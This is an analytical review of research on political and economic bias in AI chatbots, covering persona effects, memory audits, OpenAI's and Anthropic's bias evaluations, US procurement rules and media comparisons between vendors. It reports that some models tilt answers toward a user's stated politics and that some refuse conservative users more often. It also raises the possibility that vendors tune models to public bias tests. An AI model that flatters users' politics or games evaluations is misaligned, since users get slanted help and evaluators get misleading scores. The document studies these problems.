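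The biographies in POLI-SHIFT also strongly affected the models' answers. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6, while race, gender, age and education mattered little. But the asymmetry differed from the one Törnberg and Schimmel found. Compared with a user described as ideologically neutral, the liberal label moved six of the eight models further than the conservative label did. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the liberal label shifted answers by 0.46 points and the conservative label by 0.16. This doesn't directly contradict Törnberg and Schimmel, who compared partisan askers with an unidentified one rather than a neutral one, but it is a reason not to treat their eight-to-one ratio as a general fact about language models.

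A user's politics can also affect whether a model answers. On the first attempt, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave no usable rating to 26% of prompts from conservative users, 16% from liberal users and 12% from neutral ones.

A chatbot may remember earlier conversations, so a user's politics may affect its answers even when the prompt doesn't mention them. In an audit of 160 ChatGPT accounts by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, turning memory on moved the answers slightly toward the user's own party. The participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races. Some questions were economic, such as how tariffs had affected the country and whom a voter worried about the cost of living should support. Two grader models rated the answers from −3 (favoring Democrats) to +3 (favoring Republicans) and weren't told which ones used memory.

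Each account received every question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, so the project could account for random variation between answers. On average, a memory-on and a memory-off answer differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers in the same setting did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Some individual changes were much larger. For one Democrat in Michigan, whose main concern was the state of democracy, turning memory on moved the rating from 0 to −3.

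Only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote contained an explicit recommendation, so the difference seemed to come from emphasis. The Algorithms+Elections Project also found that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. The average shift is far smaller than the effect of a conservative introduction in the laboratory, perhaps because a chat history is a weaker signal than a declared party, or because the vendor has trained the product to stay neutral on elections. The audit might understate the total effect of personalization, since a chatbot often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

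### Whether a stable lean remains

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a model's political bias is a profile of how it responds to different people, not a fixed point on a scale. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also deny that stance is a fixed property of a model. Alali and colleagues cite the related view that a model whose answers change with the prompt's wording may not understand the issue, rather than have a political bias.

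Other evidence suggests that a model's average stance is stable even though individual answers vary. *MillStone* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which large models gave consistent value judgments across paraphrases, languages and question types, at times more consistently than people. Alali and colleagues tried five prompting methods, including counterarguments and translation, and found that the stance stayed the same in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Grok 3 mini changed its stance on 5 of the 24 issues, while a small Mistral model changed its stance on 19. In the test of causal predictions from published studies, five prompt variants hardly changed the average gap between the two sides.

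Ceron and colleagues assessed a model's stance only on statements where its answers passed tests of paraphrase, negation, opposite meaning, label order and repeated sampling. The larger models passed more often, and GPT-3.5 gave the same response under all six instruction templates for 83% of the statements. On the statements that passed every test, the medium and large models strongly supported a larger welfare state but also moderately supported liberal economic policy and restrictive financial policy. Rewording therefore did not account for their economic stances, which did not all fall on one side. The method can overstate stability because it discards statements that a model answers inconsistently.

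The two camps agree more than their conclusions suggest. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the left lean under standard prompts is real, and a model can have a lean without giving everyone the same answer. In practice, the camps disagree about whether a model's average under one set of prompts predicts its average under another.

Two teams could test whether models have a stable average lean by independently writing sets of ordinary prompts about the same policies. If each model's lean had the same direction and a similar size in both sets, and the models ranked in the same order, the results would support a stable average. If the leans changed sign or the ranking changed, a single score per model would be of little use. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) takes a complementary approach, measuring how much of the variation comes from the policy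 and how much from rewording. If a model has real stances, its answers should change much more when the minimum wage in the prompt goes from $9 to $25 than when only the grammar changes.

Existing results are consistent with a stable average stance towards users who don't state their politics, at least in larger models, but they are evidence against a stance that stays the same for everyone. Using the midpoints of the ranges in the table above, an equal mix of progressive and conservative users would get answers closer to Democrats' about 59% of the time, compared with about 74% for users who don't state their politics. The average still leans left, but it is a poor guide to the answers a conservative user would get.

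### Whether asking for reasons helps

Asking a model for reasons can reveal a premise it took from the prompt. Suppose a question calls the current minimum wage a "poverty wage," and the model supports a raise because "nobody should work for a poverty wage." A reader can see that the argument repeats the user's description. If the model instead cites employment studies under both the loaded wording and a neutral one, the loaded term probably had less influence, though the stated reasons may not be the real ones. It is harder to spot when a model adapts to the user's politics, because it can give a conservative user conservative arguments without mentioning those politics.

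Asking a model to justify its answer can also change the answer. Doing so lowered DeepSeek's scores in Chupilkin's experiment on international policies, and Röttger and colleagues found that some models reversed their stances between multiple choice and free text. In POLI-SHIFT, free text reduced the effect of contested terms for nine of ten models but increased the effect of premises for eight. Writing at length may help a model disregard a contested term but also lead it to elaborate on a loaded premise. This explanation is tentative because the formats also differed in other ways.

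To find out whether requiring reasons makes the model less sensitive to wording, a researcher could test both wordings with and without the requirement. If the gap between the two scores fell from 0.8 points without reasons to 0.3 with them, the requirement would have reduced the effect of wording. If both scores moved but the gap stayed at 0.8, the requirement would only have shifted the model's score.

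### A workable protocol

A test of economic lean could start with 40 specific policies, such as a $15 federal minimum wage, each with a version for it and a version against it. Reviewers from both political sides should check that the two versions are real opposites. The researcher would then write each version three times, in plain, intervention-friendly and market-friendly language. A separate test should measure the effect of premises by changing only the sentence before the policy question.

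Each version should appear in at least five templates, some based on real users' messages. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) shows that the way researchers construct prompts can change the result. In one set of prompts about AI policy from users on the same side, Grok 4.3's measured lean was −0.38 with fill-in templates and −1.23 with prompts written by a language model. The prompts should also vary the asker, and four kinds would be enough to begin with: someone with no stated identity, an ordinary person, someone on the left and someone on the right.

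A few runs of each prompt are usually enough. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated their main conditions three more times, most answers stayed the same and the results barely changed. With three runs, the whole design requires 40 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 14,400 answers per model. Running every prompt both with and without a required justification would double that number.

The researcher would compute *L* and *A* for each policy and average *L* over the policies, giving equal weight to each side's wording and to each partisan asker. The confidence interval should come from resampling whole policies and templates, not single answers. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accounted for repeated questions and user profiles, the standard errors of their ideology estimates grew by a factor of 8 to 19.

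The published result should include the spread as well as the average. For example, a model might lean 0.4 points toward intervention on average, but 0.1 under market-friendly wording and 0.7 under intervention-friendly wording. The report would also give the gap between left-wing and right-wing askers, the acquiescence term, the share of pairs that reversed and the refusal rate for each kind of asker. These figures could distinguish two models with the same average if one model's stance changed depending on the user.

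The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends repeating such measurements over time and across many topics, models and languages, despite the cost. Each round should reuse the old prompts and add some new ones. If an update reduces the measured lean on the old prompts but not on the new ones, the vendor may have trained the model on the old prompts.

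## How vendors test their own models

The political bias tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2025 mostly measure how a model treats users with different politics, not which policies it favors. The results matter commercially because the US government now demands neutrality from companies that sell it language models.

### Promises to users and to the government

OpenAI and Anthropic make similar public promises. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) begins by stating that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction." Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal that people across the political spectrum see Claude as fair. This goal covers Anthropic's own products, but businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own views, within Anthropic's usage policy.

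Vendors' promises to the federal government about their models are contractual. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers toward an ideological dogma. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma.

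Developers also may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This rule does not clearly cover an unintended lean that a model picks up from its training text.

The Office of Management and Budget turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director, Vought (2025), told agencies to put both principles into new contracts and to update their procurement policies by March 11, 2026. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, including a model or system card, which is a report on a model's training, risks and test results. They can also ask for the vendor's own bias evaluations, and Vought gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example. The memo sets no passing score. If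 a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for other agencies, then tried to write the principles into a standard contract clause. *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (Venable, 2026) describes a March draft that would let the government stop using a model that violated the principles and seek decommissioning costs from the contractor. Companies objected that they often resell or host models that other firms developed. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade coalition as arguing that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality."

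GSA issued a milder clause in late September 2026 and made it mandatory for new contracts from October 19, while formal rulemaking continues. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). They must still document their testing methods on request, and the government can evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that ideological content could mean very different things to different people. For example, officials could disagree about whether the claim that a higher minimum wage reduces poverty is ideology or a research finding.

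The executive order and Vought's memo still apply. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions in May, and the Pentagon issued contract templates for its purchasing staff on October 20. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory but that each part of the Pentagon can adapt the contract language to the risk of the purchase.

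### OpenAI's five slants

OpenAI's evaluation, from October 2025, has about 500 questions. There are 100 topics, drawn from party platforms and cultural debates, with five questions on each. The questions range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Here is an invented set about the minimum wage, modeled on OpenAI's examples about immigration:

| Slant | Question |
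|---|---|
| Liberal, charged | Why do greedy corporations get away with paying starvation wages? |
| Liberal, neutral | Why do conservatives oppose raising the minimum wage? |
| Neutral | How does the minimum wage affect workers and businesses? |
| Conservative, neutral | What are the biggest costs of a higher minimum wage? |
| Conservative, charged | Why are politicians destroying small businesses with insane wage mandates? |

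A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, checks each answer for five kinds of bias. In an answer to the first question, they might look like this:

- User invalidation: the model puts "starvation wages" in scare quotes to dismiss the user's view.
- User escalation: it adopts the user's anger and adds to it.
- Personal political expression: it presents support for a higher minimum wage as its own opinion.
- Asymmetric coverage: it discusses low pay but leaves out the possible effects on employment.
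- Political refusal: it declines to discuss the subject without a valid reason.

The grader then gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI tested only its own models. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5's scores were about 30% lower than earlier models'. Bias was rare on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate on charged ones. It usually appeared as personal opinions, asymmetric coverage or escalation. Even the reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a low score is hard to interpret without another model's score for comparison.

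The overall score also doesn't show which way a model leans. A model that often gave unsolicited market-oriented opinions could get the same score as one that often gave unsolicited intervention-oriented ones. OpenAI reports that charged liberal questions reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. This could mean that the models amplify liberal users' views more readily, but the two sets of questions may not be equally provocative. In OpenAI's immigration example, the charged liberal question calls border policy racist and mentions dying children, while the conservative one describes an invasion and asks about using the military. These questions differ in content as well as slant, much like the loaded premises in POLI-SHIFT.

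OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Those responses cover every topic, including recipes and computer code. If one response in a thousand were about politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of the political responses were biased. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rarely users ask politically slanted questions.

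### Anthropic's paired requests

Anthropic published its method a month later. It compares a model's answers to two requests from opposite political sides, rather than grading each answer separately. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence.

For example, suppose one user asks for a persuasive essay arguing that Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15, and another asks for an essay arguing that it should not. The model gives the first user three detailed paragraphs about poverty, staff turnover and consumer spending, each supported by a study. It gives the second user four bullet points about job losses and prices. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, should mark this pair as uneven. If both users get three well-supported paragraphs, the pair should pass.

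The grader also records whether the answers acknowledge opposing perspectives and whether the model refused. A clause such as "although some small employers would struggle" in the first essay would count as acknowledging one.

Anthropic tested six models, all of which their vendors have since replaced:

| Model | Even-handedness (%) | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | No |
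| Grok 4 | 96 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66 | Yes |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. Even the larger differences are harder to interpret because the models were tested with different setups, as the last column shows. Claude's system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions) includes an instruction to be balanced on political questions. Anthropic included system prompts only where they were publicly available, so GPT-5 scored its 89% without the instructions that ChatGPT users would normally get. Anthropic warns that system prompts can noticeably affect the scores. The amount of private reasoning also differed from model to model.

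The models ranked differently on the three measures. Llama 4 was the least even-handed model and had the highest refusal rate (9%), but it acknowledged opposing perspectives in 31% of its responses, nearly as often as Grok 4 (34%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (35%). Claude Opus 4.1 did so most often, at 46%.

Because the score is an average over all topics, it can hide unequal treatment of the two sides on economic policy. Suppose ten of the 150 topics were economic, with nine pairs each. A model that treated the two sides unequally in half of those 90 pairs, and equally everywhere else, would still score about 97%.

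### Why Claude and GPT-5 graded differently

Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade some of the answers, to check whether the results depended on using Claude as the grader. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on whether the treatment was even-handed in 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

The 92% agreement between graders is partly due to chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders that each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Against that baseline, 92% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.56. The graders' scores for whole models had a correlation of 0.86, compared with more than 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were the graders.

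The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. According to an appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers a subsample of 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user asked. In the minimum wage example, one user might get a full essay and the other a remark that the issue is complex and people disagree. GPT-5 could pass this pair, which Claude would fail. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was much better argued.

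Claude's stricter grading fits the usual meaning of even-handedness better, since a user who asked for an essay and got a platitude has not received equal help. But many people share the other standard, which treats any neutral-sounding answer as fair. The graders also disagreed because Anthropic could read the probabilities behind Claude's verdicts but only the written verdicts from GPT-5, so it could not set exactly the same threshold for both.

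### Political results in 2026 system cards

Anthropic now reports results from this test when it releases new models. Its *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1%. Anthropic attributes the higher even-handedness score to fairer treatment of requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user.

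A score of 98.3% means that about 23 of the 1,350 pairs fail, compared with 69 for Mythos 5. The test has little room left to show improvement, and a few unusual prompts could decide which of two models scores higher. The score is also not directly comparable with Claude Sonnet 4.5's 94% from 2025, because Sonnet 4.5 ran with a system prompt and Anthropic has since updated the evaluation. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for the versions that followed in November.

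A model can score well on even-handedness while often refusing to answer. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of an earlier card, gives Claude Mythos Preview an even-handedness score of 94.5% and a refusal rate of 13.5%, compared with 97.4% and 4.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that declines both essays about the minimum wage treats the two users equally but helps neither, so the even-handedness score needs to be read alongside the refusal rate.

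Other vendors' cards can contain much less. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) found that xAI's card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about how the company reduced it. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias." Vought's memo allows this variation because it requires agencies to request a card but does not specify which tests the card should report. The 96% for Grok 4 and the 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from Anthropic, a competitor of both xAI and Google.

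### Fair treatment and the model's own stance

OpenAI prefers these tests to the Political Compass and similar quizzes because multiple-choice questions cover few of the ways people use a chatbot. Users ask for explanations, essays and help with arguments, and these answers can be biased in emphasis or tone without stating an opinion. Röttger and colleagues' results support this objection, since models often argued for both sides when they did not have to pick an option. Anthropic adds that a model should help users form their own judgments, and a model that argues better for one side fails to do that, whatever its quiz answers would be.

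But some uses require the model to choose. A company might have a model rank policy proposals, or a voter might insist on knowing whether to support a $15 minimum wage. A model that writes equally good essays for and against a $15 minimum could still recommend it every time someone demands a decision, and its even-handedness score would not measure this. Grok 4's even-handedness score of 96% is therefore compatible with outside evaluations that placed Grok models on the left or on the right.

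Both tests touch on stance. OpenAI's grader penalizes the model for expressing any personal opinion, whichever side it favors. Some of Anthropic's prompts ask whether the model would support a policy, but the grader assesses how well the model engaged with each side. Neither test forces the model to choose between policies and defend its choice, so neither shows which economic outcomes the model would prioritize or whether its reasons lean to one side.

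The two tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. A model that agrees enthusiastically with every user would give a supporter of a $15 minimum wage a passionate case for it and an opponent an equally passionate case against it. Anthropic's main measure would rate this pair as even-handed, although the model would score poorly on opposing perspectives. OpenAI's grader would penalize both answers for escalation. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models shift toward the politics of the person asking, so a high even-handedness score may partly reflect a tendency to agree with every user.

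Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. Anthropic's grader compares the strength of the evidence in the two answers. If research on a policy points mostly in one direction, a model can give both sides equally strong evidence only by overstating one case or understating the other. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, and the executive order requires truthfulness as well as neutrality, but none of the three measures checks whether the evidence in an essay is correct.

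### Vendors as their own examiners

Hickok, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objects that Vought's memo lets vendors evaluate their own models. Vendors have a financial interest in the result and can tune a model to do well on a familiar test even if it still fails in ordinary use. Hickok recommends independent evaluation, which an earlier federal memo on buying AI required but Vought's memo does not mention.

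OpenAI and Anthropic each chose what counts as bias, wrote the questions, ran the tests and used their own models as graders. They also train their models toward the same standards. OpenAI describes its evaluation as a way to both test and train models, and Anthropic rewards Claude during training for traits such as discussing politics without revealing a liberal or conservative identity. A better score may therefore show that the training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that the model would satisfy someone with a different idea of neutrality.

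Political pressure adds to the incentive. When Anthropic published its results, Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, noted that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had publicly accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. Anthropic had been training Claude for even-handedness since early 2024, before the executive order. The order therefore did not prompt that work, but it gives the company a reason to publicize good results.

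Anthropic has partly answered the objection by releasing its prompts and grading instructions. Anyone can rerun the test with another grader, and Anthropic's own models did not come first in the 2025 comparison. OpenAI's article gives only a simplified version of its grader's instructions, which makes its scores harder to check. But publishing the prompts makes it easier for every vendor to train on them. An independent group could avoid this by writing new pairs on the same topics, keeping them private and comparing the scores with those on the public set. If a model scored 98% on Anthropic's minimum wage prompts and 85% on the private ones, the gap would suggest that it had learned the public prompts.

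## What comparisons between vendors show

Researchers and journalists outside the companies have ranked vendors' models several times since 2024. Most found that most models lean left, but they disagree about which vendor's models lean furthest. Google's Gemini models were the most biased in a ranking from January 2025 and by far the most balanced in a newspaper's test in June 2026. The models had changed in the meantime, and the two rankings measured different things.

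### The main comparisons

David Rozado, an academic based in New Zealand, ran two of the earlier comparisons. In *The Politics of AI*, written for the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, Rozado (2024) asked 24 models political questions from a British and European perspective. In almost every category of question, 23 of them gave left-leaning answers. The exception was a model designed to be right of center. Rozado explains in *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective* that the models gave long, open-ended answers rather than choosing from a list.

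Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, then combined four measures into one index for 20 conversational models. They were the similarity of a model's wording to that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, the politics of its policy recommendations, its tone toward 290 public figures, and its results on three political quizzes. To put the measures on one scale, Rozado standardized each score:

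*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*

Here *x* is the model's score on one measure, *m* is the average score on that measure and *s* is the standard deviation. The index is the mean of a model's four *z*-scores. If every model's scores shifted left by the same amount, no *z*-score would change, so the index shows which models lean further than others but not how far any of them is from neutral. Rozado accepts that a different mix of measures might give a different ranking.

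Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had the public judge the answers (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of the anonymized answers in head-to-head comparisons. They judged which answer was more biased, if either was, and in which direction.

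OpenAI's models seemed the most left-leaning, with a slant four times as large as Google's, and xAI's came second. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* (2025) that when the team repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025, Grok had become the most left-slanted and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant.

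Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reused that study's questions for the Washington Post in June. The Post queried six models through a programming interface and told them to answer in at most 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had a language model classify the answers. This classifier agreed with the reporter 98% of the time, and the results were fairly stable.

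The largest comparison, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), preceded Sweden's September 2026 election. It combined 107 policy propositions, most of them from Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as a policy brief or a tweet. Each combination had neutral, favorable and unfavorable versions, giving 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in total. A grader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts from "only pro" to "only con," with a separate category for refusals.

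The table compares results for five vendors, including results from the quizzes Brookings gave to chatbots in 2025. The Post's percentages come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

| Comparison | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado: rank among 20 models (1 = least biased) | 17 (GPT-4o) | 19 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 6 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2 (Grok Beta) | Not tested |
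| Stanford and Dartmouth: left slant perceived by Americans | Highest | Lowest | In between | Second highest, then highest in the rerun | Close to neutral |
| Brookings: results of two quizzes | Left | Refused | Sonnet 4.5 often refused | Left on one, shifted right on the other | Not tested |
| Schaul: answers with only left-leaning arguments (%) | 80 (GPT-5.5) | 7 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 (Claude Opus 4.8) | 40 (Grok 4.3) | 70 (V4 Pro) |
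| Bruinsma and colleagues: issues with mostly neutral texts, out of 107 | 77 (GPT Chat Latest) | 43 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 31 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 9 (Grok 4.3) | 11 (V4 Pro) |

Models from the same vendor can differ widely in bias. In Rozado's index, Google had both the least biased model, the small Gemma 1.1 2B, and the most biased, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### How much of this is about economics

The Stanford and Dartmouth study included several economic questions. Shibu (2025), in *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*, quotes one that asked whether the federal minimum wage should be "significantly increased or remain at its current level." The question doesn't include a modest raise as an option, so a model that would otherwise recommend $9 would have to reject both options or choose the nearer one. Another question asked whether the United States should enact additional tariffs.

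Press reports on the study give totals across all topics rather than a separate score for economic policy. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Americans saw a Democratic slant in the answers of OpenAI's o3 on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, they saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21.

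In the Post's test, GPT-5.5's answers supported single-payer health care, in which the government insures everyone, and higher taxes on the wealthy. Both positions are intervention-oriented. Answers on tariffs are harder to score, because opposing tariffs is market-oriented but conflicts with Trump's position.

One of Rozado's four measures has a similar problem. Democrats in Congress use the phrase "minimum wage" more than Republicans do, while Republicans more often use "tax increases" and "government spending." A model that writes "a higher minimum wage would destroy jobs" therefore scores as slightly more Democratic on this measure. The quizzes in the index do have a separate economic axis, on which conversational models scored left of center on average.

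The Swedish propositions include 16 on the economy, taxes and labor, such as introducing a wealth tax, lowering the corporate income tax and shortening working hours. Bruinsma and colleagues don't report a separate score for these 16, although their data would allow it. They describe Grok as standing out on issues of migration, crime and gender. The closest of these to economics is a proposition that immigrants should have to meet requirements before they receive welfare, which Grok supported more strongly than the other models did. Grok's reputation as the exception in Sweden is therefore weak evidence of its stance on taxes or wages.

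University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a comparison in which models took positions on statements from Danish candidate tests. The researchers mapped these statements on two separate axes, one economic and one libertarian–authoritarian. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

### The dispute over 30 words

GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers to the Post. A few weeks later, OpenAI's model wrote mostly neutral texts on more Swedish issues than any other model. The most likely reason for the difference is length, because the Swedish texts could run to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for several paragraphs.

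A critic who reran the Post's test objected that hardly anyone asks a chatbot to discuss politics in 30 words. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that were exclusively left-leaning fell to 62% without the word limit and to 34% without any of the Post's instructions. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share was 38% in the critic's repeat of the original test, 17% without the word limit, and 9% without any of the instructions.

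The critic also objected to the choice of questions. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Few Republicans would say yes, so "no" is not a left-wing answer. The critic then kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one. When the critic also removed the Post's instructions, exclusively left-leaning answers fell to 16% for GPT-5.5 and disappeared for Claude.

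All six models had the same 30-word limit, and Gemini still presented both sides 93% of the time. A balanced answer on the minimum wage can fit in 24 words: "Supporters argue that a higher minimum wage reduces poverty and rewards work, while opponents argue that it raises prices and eliminates some low-skilled jobs." The limit restricts how much an answer can include, but the models differed in what they included within it.

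Mentioning both sides is also a weak standard of neutrality, since a model can do so and still favor one. Even without the Post's instructions, grader models in the critic's rerun found at least a slight preference for the left in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions and 30% of Claude's.

Given this critique, 80% is therefore not a credible estimate of how often ChatGPT is one-sided in ordinary conversation. But GPT-5.5 remained more left-leaning than Claude in every version of the test, so there is better evidence for the difference between the two models than for either model's percentage. The short format is also realistic for some products, such as a voice assistant that gives one-sentence replies.

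### Other reasons the rankings disagree

Readers and coders can judge the same text differently. If an answer spends four sentences on the benefits of a higher minimum wage and one on the costs, the Post's method counts it as presenting both sides, but many readers would call it slanted. This may partly explain why DeepSeek seemed close to neutral to Americans in 2025 but gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers in 2026. The Stanford and Dartmouth study also used an older version of DeepSeek and allowed longer answers.

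Readers' politics affect their judgments too. Hall found that Republicans perceived more left slant than Democrats, although even Democrats saw it in three of the five major models. All groups gave the highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. But Hall told Harrison that users may see a factually wrong answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted.

The Swedish study uses yet another measure, in which "pro" means support for a proposition, whichever political side the proposition comes from. The propositions include both "Lower taxes" and "The rich should pay more tax." A model that argued for both would look one-sided on each, although the two stances point in opposite political directions.

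The neutral prompts may also have encouraged support. The paper's example is a request for an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro," which is close to a request to argue in favor. This could explain why no model mostly opposed any of the 107 propositions. On 50 of them, most of Grok's texts were exclusively supportive, while the same was true of GPT on only two. This difference probably has more to do with how readily each model argues for the proposition it is given than with its political leaning.

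The political center differs between countries as well. In the United States, support for tax-funded health care for everyone counts as left-wing. Sweden already has it, and the question in the voter guides was instead whether the central government should take over running it. When Bruinsma and colleagues compared the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, the center-left Social Democrats were the closest to all six models, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. They note that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

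The method also favors moderate parties. Each party's position is −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every issue, which puts it 1 point from a party that mildly agrees or disagrees and 2 points from one that completely agrees or disagrees. Its closest party would be the one with the mildest positions, whatever those positions were. This matters most for GPT, whose texts were usually neutral.

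Refusals can remove a model from a ranking. Gemini has no score on the Brookings quizzes because it refused to answer, but it may still favor one side when it writes an essay. Some vendors' models refuse more often than others. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that most chatbots in a Spanish study avoided naming a party, and that Grok and ChatGPT were the most likely to state a preference.

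Some of the contradictions are due to new model versions, such as Google's rise from near the bottom of Rozado's index with Gemini 1.5 to the top of the Post's test with Gemini 3.1. But both 2026 tests used Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a version change cannot explain why the results for those models differ. Grok's results agree on gender. It took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights in the Post's test, and in the Swedish test it supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act more strongly than the other models did.

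How researchers access a model also affects the results. Brookings used the consumer apps, while the Post and the Swedish team used programming interfaces, which may lack the instructions that vendors add to their apps. In the Stanford and Dartmouth study, a short instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that people perceived. Google and OpenAI told the Post that they could not reproduce its results, possibly because they tested the models under different conditions.

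Results for Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, differed widely between two tests. It was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on the Brookings quizzes, but in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have updated the model between the tests, or Arya's conservative stance may depend on the app's instructions or on the multiple-choice format. Arya also gave different answers to 42.5% of the questions when Brookings repeated them.

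### How much 30 questions can show

The Post's percentages match whole numbers of answers out of 30. GPT-5.5 gave 24 exclusively left-leaning answers, DeepSeek 21, Claude 13, Grok 12 and Gemini 2. If we treat the questions as a sample from a larger set of similar ones, the standard error of the difference between two models' shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / 30 + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / 30]

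For GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, the standard error of the difference is √(0.16/30 + 0.21/30), or about 11 percentage points. The measured difference is 10 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −12 to +32, and DeepSeek could easily be the more one-sided of the two. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is 73 points, with an interval from 56 to 90. Gemini also differs clearly from Grok, the next lowest, by 33 points, with an interval from 14 to 53.

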